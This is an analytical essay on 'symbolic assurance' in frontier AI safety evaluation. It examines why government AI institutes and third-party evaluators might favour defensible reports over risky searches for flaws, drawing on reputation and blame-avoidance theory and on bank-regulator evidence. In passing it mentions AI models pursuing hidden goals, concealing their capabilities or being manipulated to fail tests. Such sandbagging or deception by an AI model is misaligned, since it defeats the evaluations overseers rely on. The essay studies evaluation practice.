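# Symbolic assurance in AI safety evaluation: when government institutes and third-party evaluators favour defensible output over finding risks

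## What is symbolic assurance, and who evaluates frontier AI?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, made by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The skills that let a model debug software or explain a laboratory procedure can also help someone break into a network or make a weapon. The companies that sell the models have an interest in how that risk looks to outsiders. Since 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. Like these institutes, third-party evaluators, organisations outside both the developer and the government, give models test tasks, try to bypass their safeguards and write up what they find.

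Symbolic assurance is evaluation output that raises confidence in safety without a matching rise in the chance of detecting serious risk. A substantive finding, by contrast, is a specific, checkable result about a hazard or a failed safeguard that could change a decision. For example, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis, the UK's institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025.

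Symbolic assurance differs from fraud, in which an evaluator knowingly makes a false claim, such as reporting five hundred test runs when it did fifty. Symbolic assurance can occur even when the report is accurate. The evaluator may have done all five hundred runs exactly as described, though none was ever likely to expose a flaw.

Incompetence is closer to symbolic assurance, since a badly built test also reassures people without detecting risks. But better hiring and training will fix incompetence, and they won't stop a capable team from choosing safe, presentable tests if it has reasons to prefer them.

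Then there is honest failure. Every search misses things. If an evaluator looks hard, misses a flaw, and has told its readers how often its methods miss, nobody's confidence has risen further than it should have. So a single miss, even an embarrassing one, doesn't show that the assurance was symbolic. (Nor does the definition depend on anyone's motives, which is just as well, because outsiders can rarely establish them.)

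### Edelman and Power

The idea is decades older than frontier AI. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence*, the political scientist Murray Edelman (1960) asked why people stay quiet about business regulation that does little for them. He distinguished between two things a group may want from a policy: resources, meaning goods or freedom to act, and symbols suggesting that someone has suppressed a threat to the group. People who receive only the symbols may still feel satisfied and stop pressing their demands.

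Edelman (1973) argued in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs* that if private gas and electricity companies raised their rates every year or two with no pretence of supervision, customers would protest and demand tight regulation. When a state commission approves the same increases, few complain. Economists had concluded that utility laws typically did little to keep rates low, yet it seemed reasonable to most people that rates would be higher without them. This was possible because the facts were ambiguous and the public was anxious, and people in that position are eager to believe that a publicised action has the effect it is supposed to have.

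Edelman thought officials could offer symbolic reassurance without lying. They want reassurance too, and in his view the most powerful political symbols come from people who believe in them. He also thought such reassurance was limited where people can check the result themselves, as residents who want a traffic light can see whether they have got one. AI testing is different because hardly anyone can judge for themselves whether a model would help a novice culture a pathogen.

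To show that utility commissions were largely symbolic, Edelman could point to economists' studies of how regulation affected prices. His argument is difficult to apply to AI evaluation because showing that an evaluation is symbolic requires a similar independent measure of what the evaluators missed.

Michael Power, who teaches accounting at the London School of Economics, extended the question from politics to inspection in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits joined financial ones, and traced it to political demands for accountability and control. Auditors often can't inspect the thing people care about, such as the quality of teaching, so they inspect the organisation's system for managing it, such as its forms and sign-offs.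 An organisation can become very good at passing these inspections without becoming much better at teaching. The AI equivalent would be an evaluator who confirms that a developer has a written safety policy and followed every step of it. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the model will help someone attack a power grid.

Critics of the book asked what mechanism makes these effects persist and change. Power (2024) responds in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* with a model of how the audit trail shapes the organisations that keep it.

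### Misses, false alarms and the detection rate

Three terms help describe symbolic assurance quantitatively, which neither Edelman nor Power does. A miss is a serious problem that the evaluation did not find. A false alarm is a reported problem that is not real or does not matter. The detection rate is the share of the serious problems present that an evaluation finds.

Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a serious flaw. Two evaluators each test all 100 and issue reports of equal length, polish and confidence. Evaluator A finds 2 of the flawed models and Evaluator B finds 6. Assume for now that neither raises a false alarm.

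| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models found | 2 | 6 |
| Misses | 8 | 4 |
| Detection rate | 20% | 60% |
| Models with a clean report | 98 | 94 |
| Share of clean reports that hide a flaw | 8.2% | 4.3% |

Before any testing, a model picked at random had a 10% chance of a serious flaw. A clean report from Evaluator A lowers that chance only slightly, to 8.2%, while one from Evaluator B lowers it to 4.3%. In general, if a share *p* of models is flawed and the evaluator's detection rate is *d*, the chance that a model with a clean report is flawed is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Either report gives symbolic assurance if it leads a reader to think the model is almost certainly sound, because that belief is stronger than the evidence justifies, especially for Evaluator A.

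If Evaluator B also raises 6 false alarms, half of its 12 warnings are wrong, and six developers have a legitimate grievance. Evaluator A's warnings are all correct. Yet Evaluator B's clean reports are still more reliable, because 4 of its 88 miss a flaw, compared with 8 of Evaluator A's 98.

Real evaluators don't know that the number to find is 10. They also work in stages, and misses accumulate from one stage to the next. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024, describes the institute's sequence. It starts with quick automated tests. If those find something concerning, staff follow with manual work and some red-teaming, in which experts probe the model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The institute reserves its most intensive tests, which can take several weeks, for large jumps in capability or worrying results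 from the previous stage.

The AI Security Institute acknowledged that the quick tests have low accuracy, and it left open how far they can replace the deeper ones, since they may miss flaws (false negatives). Experts never examine the flaws that the quick tests miss. In a hypothetical example, if the quick tests catch 60% of serious flaws and the deeper tests catch 80% of those passed on to them, the whole sequence catches 48%.

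### The evaluators

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together. All three are technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and none has regulatory powers. IAPS notes that some analysts worry a close, productive relationship with industry might affect the institutes' impartiality.

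The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it in February 2025, and funds it. AISI tests whether models can help with chemical and biological misuse or cyberattacks, what they can do on their own, how they affect people and society, and how well their safeguards hold. In 2026 it also published work on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily, often before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and point out that it relies on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share models.

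Members of Parliament see the same gap. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists statutory powers of access to models and independent verification of developers' safety claims among the things the UK lacks. Ministers seem in no hurry to legislate. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a UK AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

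The American institute is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and in June 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on much of its published work. NIST's official description uses its present name as the title, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. According to that description, the centre runs unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also looks for back doors in the systems of foreign adversaries, and has the separate task of guarding American technology against burdensome regulation abroad.

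American developers give the centre access to their models through voluntary agreements. Early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but they did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the testing. An executive order of June 2026 created another voluntary route, under which developers may give the government access to a new model for 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The wider US government has stronger powers. The Congressional Research Service mentions that it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, but the centre's own agreements give it no comparable power.

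The centre can evaluate some models without the developer's cooperation. Several of the assessments that NIST lists are of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The federal government funds the centre's work with about $10 million a year, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

Unlike the other evaluators, the EU AI Office can legally compel companies to cooperate. It is part of the European Commission, is funded by the EU budget, and enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a post on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that the office's AI Safety Unit evaluates models much as the institutes do, but that the office can also request information from model providers and impose sanctions. A legal right to examine a model doesn't guarantee a thorough examination, though, and an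 evaluator with full powers could still have Evaluator A's 20% detection rate.

Private evaluators cannot compel developers to cooperate. METR, a non-profit in California, is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can finish on its own. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests models for deceptive behaviour, such as pursuing a hidden goal or concealing what they can do. METR relies mainly on donations, and Apollo started out on philanthropic grants. Other evaluators are paid by the developers they examine. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that alternatives to this arrangement are urgently needed.

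Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessment relies on public information and on products that anyone can use. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and it can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much an audit can establish. The lowest corresponds to the best of current practice, and at the lower levels auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo, who are well placed to know what the contracts are like but also have a professional stake in deeper audits.

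### Why weak testing is hard to see

All of these bodies answer to several audiences. Ministers are the most obvious audience for a government institute. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and Downing Street published the letter the next day. Developers read the detailed findings and decide whether to grant access again. Journalists rely on what is public, while funders, whether a treasury or a donor, want visible results for their money. Other researchers can scrutinise the methods, and AISI has made that easier by releasing Inspect, its testing software, as open source. None of these audiences routinely sees the risks that an evaluation missed.

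Strong and weak tests will both find no risks in a safe model, but a weak test may well miss the risks in a dangerous one. A clean result is therefore only as informative as the test, which readers have to judge from a description.

Even a candid description of an evaluation may not settle much. In its 2024 account, the AI Security Institute wrote that it was far from being able to claim that its tests drew out the most a well-motivated user could get from a model. It had found that a model's performance varied greatly across areas of cybersecurity, so weak performance in one area is little evidence of weakness in the others. It also said that someone might manipulate future systems to fail particular tests, and it thought the science too young for an evaluation to certify any system as safe. These caveats are well calibrated, but a reader who sees only the headline that the government has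 tested a model misses them all. Symbolic assurance can arise in this way even when the report is not at fault.

An attacker or a later tester sometimes finds a flaw that the first tester missed. Even then, it is hard to assign blame. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company adjusts its model and the software around it, so a flaw found in June may not have existed when the model was tested in March.

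Political scientists have long studied how agencies behave when outsiders struggle to judge their work. Much of this research concerns agency reputation, meaning what an organisation's audiences believe about its abilities, aims and conduct. The evidence comes from older regulators, such as those for medicines, food and banks, and no study appears to have applied it directly to AI safety institutes. Expecting AISI or METR to respond to criticism as a drug regulator does is a fairly large extrapolation. Drug regulators have legal powers and decades of decisions to examine, while most AI evaluators have been working for only a few years and still need developers' permission to access their models.

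## Why might an honest evaluator prefer a defensible report to a risky search?

The main theory of agency reputation comes from Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studied how US federal agencies gained independence from politicians. In his account, a good reputation helps an agency win public support, keep its freedom to decide and survive political attacks. Agencies therefore watch their audiences closely and shape their work with them in mind. Maor (2016), in *Missing Areas in the Bureaucratic Reputation Framework*, quotes Carpenter's advice for explaining a regulator's behaviour: "look at the audience, and look at the threats". The threats are criticism or events that could damage the agency's reputation with its audiences.

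An agency's reputation is always for something specific, such as protecting public health, and different audiences look for different things. Carpenter distinguishes four dimensions of reputation. The right-hand column applies them to AI evaluators, which he did not study.

| Dimension | What audiences ask | What an AI evaluator could point to |
|---|---|---|
| Performative | Does the agency do its job effectively? | Serious flaws that it found and the developer fixed |
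| Moral | Does it protect people, and is it honest and fair? | A prompt public warning about a dangerous model |
| Procedural | Did it follow the proper rules in reaching its decision? | A test protocol that it published in advance and kept to |
| Technical | Does it have the expertise and methods that the work requires? | Well-qualified staff and careful statistics |

An AI evaluator can show its procedures and technical skill in every report, whether or not it finds any risks. Its performance is harder to show because it depends largely on the share of risks it detects, which no audience can observe. An evaluator that wants a good reputation therefore has a reason to put effort into displaying its procedures and skill.

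*Reputation management in societal security* (Christensen and Lodge, 2016) compared how intelligence, flood defence and food safety organisations in five European countries presented themselves online. Their self-presentation varied more by task than by country. Christensen and Lodge point out that an agency struggles to prove its effectiveness when its results are hard to measure, and that following procedure doesn't guarantee results. Intelligence services also have to keep part of their work secret. AI evaluators share both difficulties. For example, an evaluator that finds a way to extract weapons advice from a model can't safely publish the method.

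An agency may respond to criticism by communicating more. *Reputation and bureaucratic politics* (Rimkutė, 2022) describes how the European Chemicals Agency responded when the weedkiller glyphosate became a political controversy in Europe. An agency official recalled that it wrote question-and-answer pages and put far more information on its website than usual. This made the agency more transparent, but it doesn't show that the agency got better at identifying dangerous chemicals.

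### Blame avoidance

Audiences may react more strongly to failure than to success. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters tend to be more sensitive to losses than to gains (negativity bias). To avoid blame, politicians may keep an awkward issue off the agenda, find a scapegoat, pass the decision to someone else or join the winning side.

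Weaver also thought that politicians would give up discretion to avoid blame, even when using it could bring them credit. For example, legislators who tie pensions to inflation lose the chance to announce a generous rise each year, but nobody can blame them for choosing a small one. Similarly, an AI evaluator that commits to a fixed list of tests loses some chances to find something remarkable, but nobody can accuse it of choosing the wrong tests for a particular model.

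Government institutes answer to elected officials. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, the researchers Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan found that elected officials who saw performance data became more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data showed poor performance. If ministers treat AI institutes the same way, one embarrassing error could hurt an institute more than several real findings would help it.

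Christopher Hood, a political scientist at Oxford, later sorted blame avoidance into presentational, agency and policy strategies.

Presentational strategies affect how people see an event. Officials may describe it favourably or avoid publicity until attention moves elsewhere. An AI evaluator could open its summary with the four hundred tests a model passed and mention the untested areas only in an appendix. It could also say nothing in public about a model it found hard to assess, much as regulators in other fields have sometimes responded to criticism with strategic silence.

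Agency strategies (the term doesn't refer to government agencies) allocate formal responsibility. An AI evaluator could contract out its riskiest testing, publish jointly with another institute or emphasise that the developer alone decides whether to release the model. Such arrangements don't always shift the blame. Hood (2002) mentions in *The Risk Game and the Blame Game* that voters seem to have blamed politicians for problems with drinking water after the 1989 privatisation of water companies in England and Wales.

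Hood also describes a dilemma for politicians who want to shift blame to expert advisers. If they pick experts from a single school of thought, the advice will probably be unanimous, which makes the experts easier to blame if it proves wrong. But experts from other schools are then more likely to contest the advice, and the politicians end up sharing the blame. A minister who relies on one AI evaluator with one preferred method could face the same problem.

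Policy strategies affect the detection rate most because they change the work itself. Officials choose activities and procedures that leave them less exposed to blame, for instance by following a protocol or doing what everyone else does. An AI evaluator could run the same benchmarks as every other institute, so that if the model later proves dangerous, they will all have missed the flaw. The evaluator could also avoid questions where critics can attack almost any answer, such as whether a model is hiding its abilities.

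Many of these choices have respectable reasons behind them. Joint testing brings in expertise, and common benchmarks let readers compare models. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, found the same mixture of purposes in British risk regulation. They studied six areas, from dangerous dogs to pesticide residues, and looked closely at three that faced strong demands for openness, including the supervision of people released from custody after sexual offences against children.

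The Sex Offenders Act 1997 required the police to record sex offenders' names and addresses. That made it easier to blame the police and probation services if someone on the register offended again. The services began to share more information and responsibility, and adopted written checklists for assessing risk. Sharing information helped them manage offenders, but it also spread the blame. The checklists helped them direct scarce resources, and many of Hood and Rothstein's interviewees said the checklists also limited blame by giving officials a procedural defence. An outsider who saw only the checklist couldn't have told which purpose mattered more.

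Blame avoidance continues after a failure becomes public. *Confront or concede?* discusses what Hood and his collaborators call the staged retreat. Politicians first deny that the problem is severe, then that they are responsible, and finally that they deserve punishment, moving to the next defence only when the last one fails. An AI evaluator that missed a flaw could argue in turn, perhaps truthfully, that the flaw is hard to exploit, that the developer changed the model after the test, and that three days of access were too few for anyone to find it. *Confront or concede?* also questions how universal the pattern is, because countries where parties share power may differ from countries where the majority governs alone in the behaviour they expect and accept.

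### Risk to the public and risk to the regulator

*A theory of risk colonization* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) explains why a conscientious regulator might spend more and more of its time protecting itself. It distinguishes societal risks, which threaten members of society and their environment, from institutional risks, which threaten regulatory organisations or the legitimacy of their rules and methods. For example, a model that helps someone make a pathogen poses a societal risk, while a headline reporting that the national AI institute had tested the model and found nothing poses an institutional one.

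Regulators can't prevent every harm, because they have limited money and information, the companies they regulate don't always comply, and rules have unintended effects. In *Colonised by Risk*, Rothstein (2006) argues that closer scrutiny makes these limits more dangerous to the regulator. Staff have to record failures and anticipate potential ones, and auditors define new categories of failure. All of this gives critics something to cite, so managing institutional risk becomes routine.

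Describing a problem in terms of risk gives regulators some protection from blame. If a regulator has said in advance that a hazard has a small probability, harm that later occurs doesn't necessarily show that the regulator was wrong. Rothstein uses this to explain why independent regulators such as the US Environmental Protection Agency developed risk-assessment tools in the 1980s. Ministers could justify a traditional department's decisions, and blame could get lost in its confusing structure. Independent agencies faced tighter scrutiny and needed their own ways to justify their decisions.

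Regulators can also fail when scrutiny is weak. Rothstein's example is BSE, or mad cow disease. British authorities failed to enforce the BSE controls in slaughterhouses in the early 1990s, and he uses the case to show how failures can go undetected until too late. Rothstein and colleagues allow that managing institutional risk can have good or bad effects, because it changes how regulators pay attention to societal risk. It might lead an AI institute to write better disclaimers, or to look harder for the flaw that would embarrass it.

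### A worked example

An invented example shows how an honest evaluator could choose the worse test. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a serious flaw, and the evaluator has time for only one of two methods. A standard test suite detects 20% of flaws and wrongly flags 1% of sound models. A deep probe, in which experts spend weeks investigating anything that looks odd, detects 60% of flaws but wrongly flags 10% of sound models.

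A false alarm costs the evaluator 10 units of blame with either method. A miss brings 5 units of blame after the standard suite and 10 after the probe. The lower figure reflects the procedural defence that Hood and Rothstein found in checklists. An evaluator that ran the usual tests can say that anyone would have missed the flaw, but it can't say so after using a probe it designed itself. Society loses 100 units per miss and 10 per false alarm with either method.

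| | Standard suite | Deep probe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a miss | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 |
| Probability of a false alarm | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Expected blame for misses | 0.08 × 5 = 0.40 | 0.04 × 10 = 0.40 |
| Expected blame for false alarms | 0.009 × 10 = 0.09 | 0.09 × 10 = 0.90 |
| Evaluator's total expected blame | 0.49 | 1.30 |
| Society's expected loss | 8.09 | 4.90 |

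The evaluator minimises blame by choosing the suite, although society would be much better off with the probe. The probe halves the number of misses, but the evaluator gets twice as much blame for each one as it would with the suite, so its total blame for misses stays the same. The probe also adds blame by producing more false alarms. The evaluator can therefore prefer the suite without lying or hiding anything.

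Now suppose that the evaluator receives the same blame, *m*, for every miss, whichever method it used. Expected blame is then 0.08*m* + 0.09 for the suite and 0.04*m* + 0.90 for the probe. The probe is better for the evaluator when 0.04*m* is greater than 0.81, which means *m* must exceed 20.25. Blaming misses equally is therefore not enough by itself to make the evaluator choose the probe. If every miss brought 10 units of blame, the evaluator would still choose the suite, with expected blame of 0.89 against 1.30. In this example, the evaluator chooses the probe only if a miss draws roughly twice as much blame as a false alarm.

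The general rule is as follows. Let *p* be the probability of a flaw and *a* the blame for a false alarm. Let Δ*d* be the probe's advantage in detection rate and Δ*f* its additional rate of false alarms. The evaluator prefers the probe when

*m* / *a* > (1 − *p*)Δ*f* / (*p*Δ*d*).

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.09 / (0.1 × 0.4) = 2.025.

The rule also shows that an evaluator can prefer standard tests for reasons other than avoiding blame. If serious flaws are rare, most models the probe examines are sound, so it raises many false alarms. With society's losses of 100 and 10, the suite is the better choice for everyone once fewer than about 2.2% of models have the flaw. Outsiders who criticise an evaluator for choosing the suite therefore need some idea of how common serious flaws are.

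### When concern for reputation improves detection

So far, concern for reputation has made the evaluator worse at finding flaws, but Carpenter's best-known case suggests that it can have the opposite effect. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he examined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. The agency's most famous success came in the early 1960s, when an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the approval of the sedative thalidomide because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and her decision helped give the FDA a reputation for protecting patients.

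An agency with that kind of name has a lot to lose from a superficial review. If it approves a dangerous drug, patients suffer visible injuries and everyone knows who let the drug onto the market. Its reputation also gives it power over companies, which have a reason to test their drugs more carefully if they expect the FDA to look hard. (Other pressures can work against this, including deadlines for reviewing drugs.)

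Maor explains that, in Carpenter's account, agencies build a distinctive reputation by showing that they can provide something no other body offers. An AI evaluator could want a similar reputation. If it becomes known for finding flaws that developers overlooked, its clean reports become more valuable, so developers may welcome its approval. A series of easy passes followed by a public disaster could ruin that reputation. An evaluator that plans to operate for decades might therefore regard symbolic assurance as the greatest threat to its reputation.

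Rimkutė's discussion of moral reputation supports this view. Regulators can build such a reputation by issuing timely public alerts, reviewing new evidence regularly and protecting people from emerging risks. A warning that proves right would improve both the moral and the performative reputation of an AI institute.

In the worked example, with the original blame costs and the discount for the standard suite, the probe carries 0.81 units more expected blame than the suite. The probe finds a flaw in 6% of models and the suite in 2%, so if each real finding earns the evaluator *c* units of credit, the probe earns an extra 0.04*c*. This outweighs the extra blame only if *c* exceeds 20.25, which means one real finding must earn about twice the blame cost of one false alarm. Weaver's negativity bias is a reason to doubt that audiences give that much credit, although the FDA earned lasting credit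 from thalidomide.

Rimkutė quotes the political scientists Anthony Bertelli and Madalina Busuioc, who warn that agencies can also use a strong reputation to deflect oversight and disguise regulatory failures, at least for a while. An AI evaluator that became known for one major discovery could later run weak tests without anyone noticing.

### What decides between the two

Blame avoidance and Carpenter's account of the FDA make opposite predictions, but both assume that officials respond to what their audiences can do to them. Much of the disagreement can be explained by how much missing a risk hurts the evaluator. That harm depends on whether the miss is discovered, whether anyone traces it to the evaluator, and how badly the audience that finds out can hurt the evaluator.

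In the example, *m* was the average blame per miss. It equals *v* × *t* × *M*, where *v* is the probability that a miss comes to light, *t* is the probability that people then trace it to the evaluator, and *M* is the blame the evaluator then receives. Suppose that *M* is 100, equal to society's loss. If half of all misses come to light and people trace a third of those to the evaluator, *m* is about 16.7 and the evaluator chooses the suite. If people instead trace half of the misses that come to light, *m* rises to 25 and the evaluator chooses the probe.

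Both probabilities are fairly high for the FDA. Doctors and patients notice many serious injuries from drugs, though sometimes only after years. A drug's chemical composition stays the same after approval, and only one agency could have approved it for the American market.

AI evaluators are probably less likely to be held responsible for the risks they miss. Some misses surface quickly because researchers publish new ways around a model's safeguards. But if a model helps a criminal plan an attack, investigators may never learn of its role. Misses are also hard to trace to one evaluator because several organisations may have tested the model. Each can cite Brundage and colleagues' warning about changing systems and argue that the flaw might have appeared after its test. Most evaluators also have no power to approve or block a release, so they can say the decision wasn't theirs. These are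 inferences from how AI testing works, and they could change if developers kept old versions of models for later testing.

The evaluator's choice also depends on who can harm it. Rimkutė writes that agencies will do their utmost to satisfy the audiences on which their legitimacy, power and autonomy depend most. A private evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test its models may fear false alarms above all, because the developer resents them and can end the relationship. If a false alarm did such an evaluator 40 units of harm instead of 10, a miss would have to do it more than 81 units of harm before it chose the probe. If its main audience were a parliament that forgave honest false alarms, so that each did only 2 units of harm, the threshold would fall to 4.05. An evaluator can therefore care about its reputation and still test superficially, if the audience with the most power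 over it punishes false alarms heavily.

Raising the penalty for a miss indefinitely isn't a solution either. Suppose the evaluator can also warn about every model without testing any. This avoids all misses but raises false alarms for the 90% of models that are sound, giving an expected loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9. With equal blame for misses under every method, warning about every model becomes the evaluator's best choice once *m* exceeds 202.5. Society's expected loss would also be 9, which is worse than the standard suite's 8.09. When *m* is between 20.25 and 202.5, the evaluator and society both prefer the probe.

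Hood and Rothstein found a mild form of this excessive caution in the supervision of released offenders. People could easily trace a new offence to the officials who had assessed the offender, and local police and probation officials leaned towards conservative assessments to protect themselves. This put a heavier burden on some local authorities and housing organisations. The same officials also relied on checklists as a procedural defence. Fear of blame can evidently make people both more cautious and more bureaucratic, so the two predictions aren't always alternatives.

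### Reputation and rigidity in 34 US agencies

The deep probe depends on staff who try unusual ideas and follow up odd results, so it would suffer if agencies under attack discouraged that kind of work. Boon, Wynen and Verhoest (2023), in *Do reputational threats influence the rigidity of US agencies?*, tested a closely related idea on 34 US federal organisations between 1998 and 2010. According to threat-rigidity theory, managers who feel threatened turn to what they can control. They centralise decisions, formalise procedures and seek less information from their staff, and the organisation becomes less flexible and innovative.

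Boon and colleagues measured reputation with an existing dataset of sentiment scores for each agency, based on congressional speeches. For every three-year period, they recorded whether an agency's reputation had worsened and how much it had fluctuated. They measured rigidity with federal employees' answers to survey questions, such as whether they felt encouraged to find better ways of doing things and whether their agency rewarded creativity.

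Agencies became more rigid when their reputations worsened or fluctuated more, and the effect of fluctuation held even if the overall direction was neutral or positive. In the main model, a worsening reputation went with an increase of 0.062 on the rigidity scale (standard error 0.028). The coefficient for fluctuation was 0.882 (standard error 0.240). Boon and colleagues found no sign that the two threats reinforced each other, though they had expected this.

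The main model controlled for each agency's rigidity in the previous two years, because rigid agencies tend to stay rigid and may earn bad reputations for that reason. The researchers also found that past reputation helped to predict later rigidity (p = 0.029), though only 18 of the organisations had the complete data this test needed. The result supports their view that reputational threats cause rigidity, but another factor, such as a budget crisis, could still produce both the threats and the rigidity.

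There are other reasons for caution. The surveys behind the rigidity scores cover only eight of the thirteen years, so the scores for the other five must come from the statistical model that combines the surveys. Many of the organisations are entire departments, such as the State Department and the Treasury, whose work has little in common with testing a product for hidden flaws. Members of Congress are also only one audience, although Boon and colleagues chose them partly because they expected congressional criticism to have an especially strong effect.

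The result for fluctuating reputations may be more relevant to AI evaluators, since a young institute's standing can rise or fall with every major model release. But Boon and colleagues used surveys of how flexible and innovative employees found their workplace, and did not measure how many problems an agency detected. A rigid agency with good routine tests could still find more flaws than a flexible agency with poor ones.

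## What does the record of financial regulators show?

Banking is a good place to check whether fear of criticism makes regulators miss problems. When a bank fails publicly, outsiders learn that something was wrong and can find out which agency examined it. Researchers have also obtained the confidential ratings that examiners gave to individual banks.

### Answering critics, or staying silent

Maor, Gilad and Ben-Nun Bloom (2013), in *Organizational Reputation, Regulatory Talk, and Strategic Silence*, collected public opinions about Israel's banking regulator from 1998 to mid-2009 and recorded whether it responded. The regulator, a unit of the central bank with several tasks, tended to stay silent about tasks for which its reputation was strong and about matters outside its jurisdiction. It was more likely to respond to opinions about core tasks for which its reputation was weaker or still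 developing.

Maor and his co-authors use the term "strategic silence" for a deliberate decision not to respond. Silence can keep an agency from being associated with a problem, and it avoids setting a standard that critics could later hold the agency to. In *Taking Stock*, Maor explains that to stay silent, an agency has to control its communications centrally, write blackout rules and deter staff from breaking them. He also warns that outsiders can't assume an agency chose to stay silent, because politicians may have pressed it to.

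The same team later studied what the regulator said when it did reply, covering the years 1996 to 2012 (Gilad, Maor and Ben-Nun Bloom, 2015, *Organizational Reputation, the Content of Public Allegations, and Regulatory Communication*). The regulator tended to deny charges that it regulated too much. It was more likely to admit a problem when critics called it too lenient, but it mostly blamed someone else.

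Bach, Jugl and colleagues, in *Regulatory agencies, reputational threats, and communicative responses*, ran a similar test on BaFin, Germany's supervisor of banks, insurers and securities markets. They found 4,312 articles in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, a leading newspaper, that mentioned BaFin between 2002 and 2016, of which 710 contained a judgment about the agency. Coders recorded whether each judgment was positive or negative, who made it, and which of Carpenter's four dimensions of reputation it concerned. BaFin responded in only 101 of the 710 articles, or 14%.

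The odds that BaFin responded were 6.1 times as high for negative articles as for positive ones. If BaFin replied in 4% of positive articles, for example, that ratio would mean replies in about 20% of negative ones, a probability about five times as high. The odds were also 1.9 times as high when an article judged BaFin's performance, and 2.4 times as high when it judged whether BaFin had followed proper procedure. Judgments about expertise or morality made no clear difference.

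Bach and colleagues attribute this to BaFin's weak points. Of the articles that dealt only with performance, 71% were negative, compared with 50% of those that dealt only with expertise. BaFin seems to have defended its performance, where coverage was more negative, rather than relying on its technical credentials.

BaFin was also more likely to respond to judgments by governing parties, other public bodies and international political actors. Judgments by outside experts and citizens had no clear effect on whether it responded. The largest odds ratio, 13.5, was for judgments by current and former employees, apparently because BaFin tended to agree with them. BaFin was also more likely to respond to private companies, although Bach and colleagues had expected it to settle such disagreements privately.

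The study relies on only one newspaper, and it counts BaFin as silent whenever an article printed no response. The researchers also inferred BaFin's reputation from the same articles in which they looked for its replies. More importantly for symbolic assurance, neither the German nor the Israeli research measured supervision itself. A regulator could answer its critics selectively and still examine banks thoroughly.

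### Stress tests in America and Europe

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe downturn and whether it would still have enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Regulators who publish the results during a crisis usually hope to calm investors, so the test serves as a form of assurance. Later events show fairly quickly how well founded that assurance was.

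| | US, May 2009 | EU, July 2010 | EU, July 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Banks short of capital | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Total shortfall | $75 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |

The Federal Reserve and other US regulators projected losses of about $600 billion over two years at the 19 banks. They published each bank's results by name, and Bank of America had to add about $34 billion in capital. Before the results came out, the Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it from investors. Only GMAC, a car-finance company, needed more money from the Treasury to cover its capital shortfall.

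*The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014), by Morgan, Peristiani and Savino of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines how banks' share prices reacted to the stress test. Investors had largely worked out which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. The published shortfalls were therefore substantive findings, and they forced banks to act.

Some banks that passed the European tests needed rescuing within months. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed in July 2010. By the end of November, the Irish government had agreed to an €85 billion rescue by the EU and the International Monetary Fund, largely because of its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July 2011 with a projected capital ratio of 10.4%, against a pass mark of 5%. In October, Belgium paid €4 billion to take over Dexia's Belgian arm, and three governments offered up to €90 billion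 in guarantees for the rest of the group.

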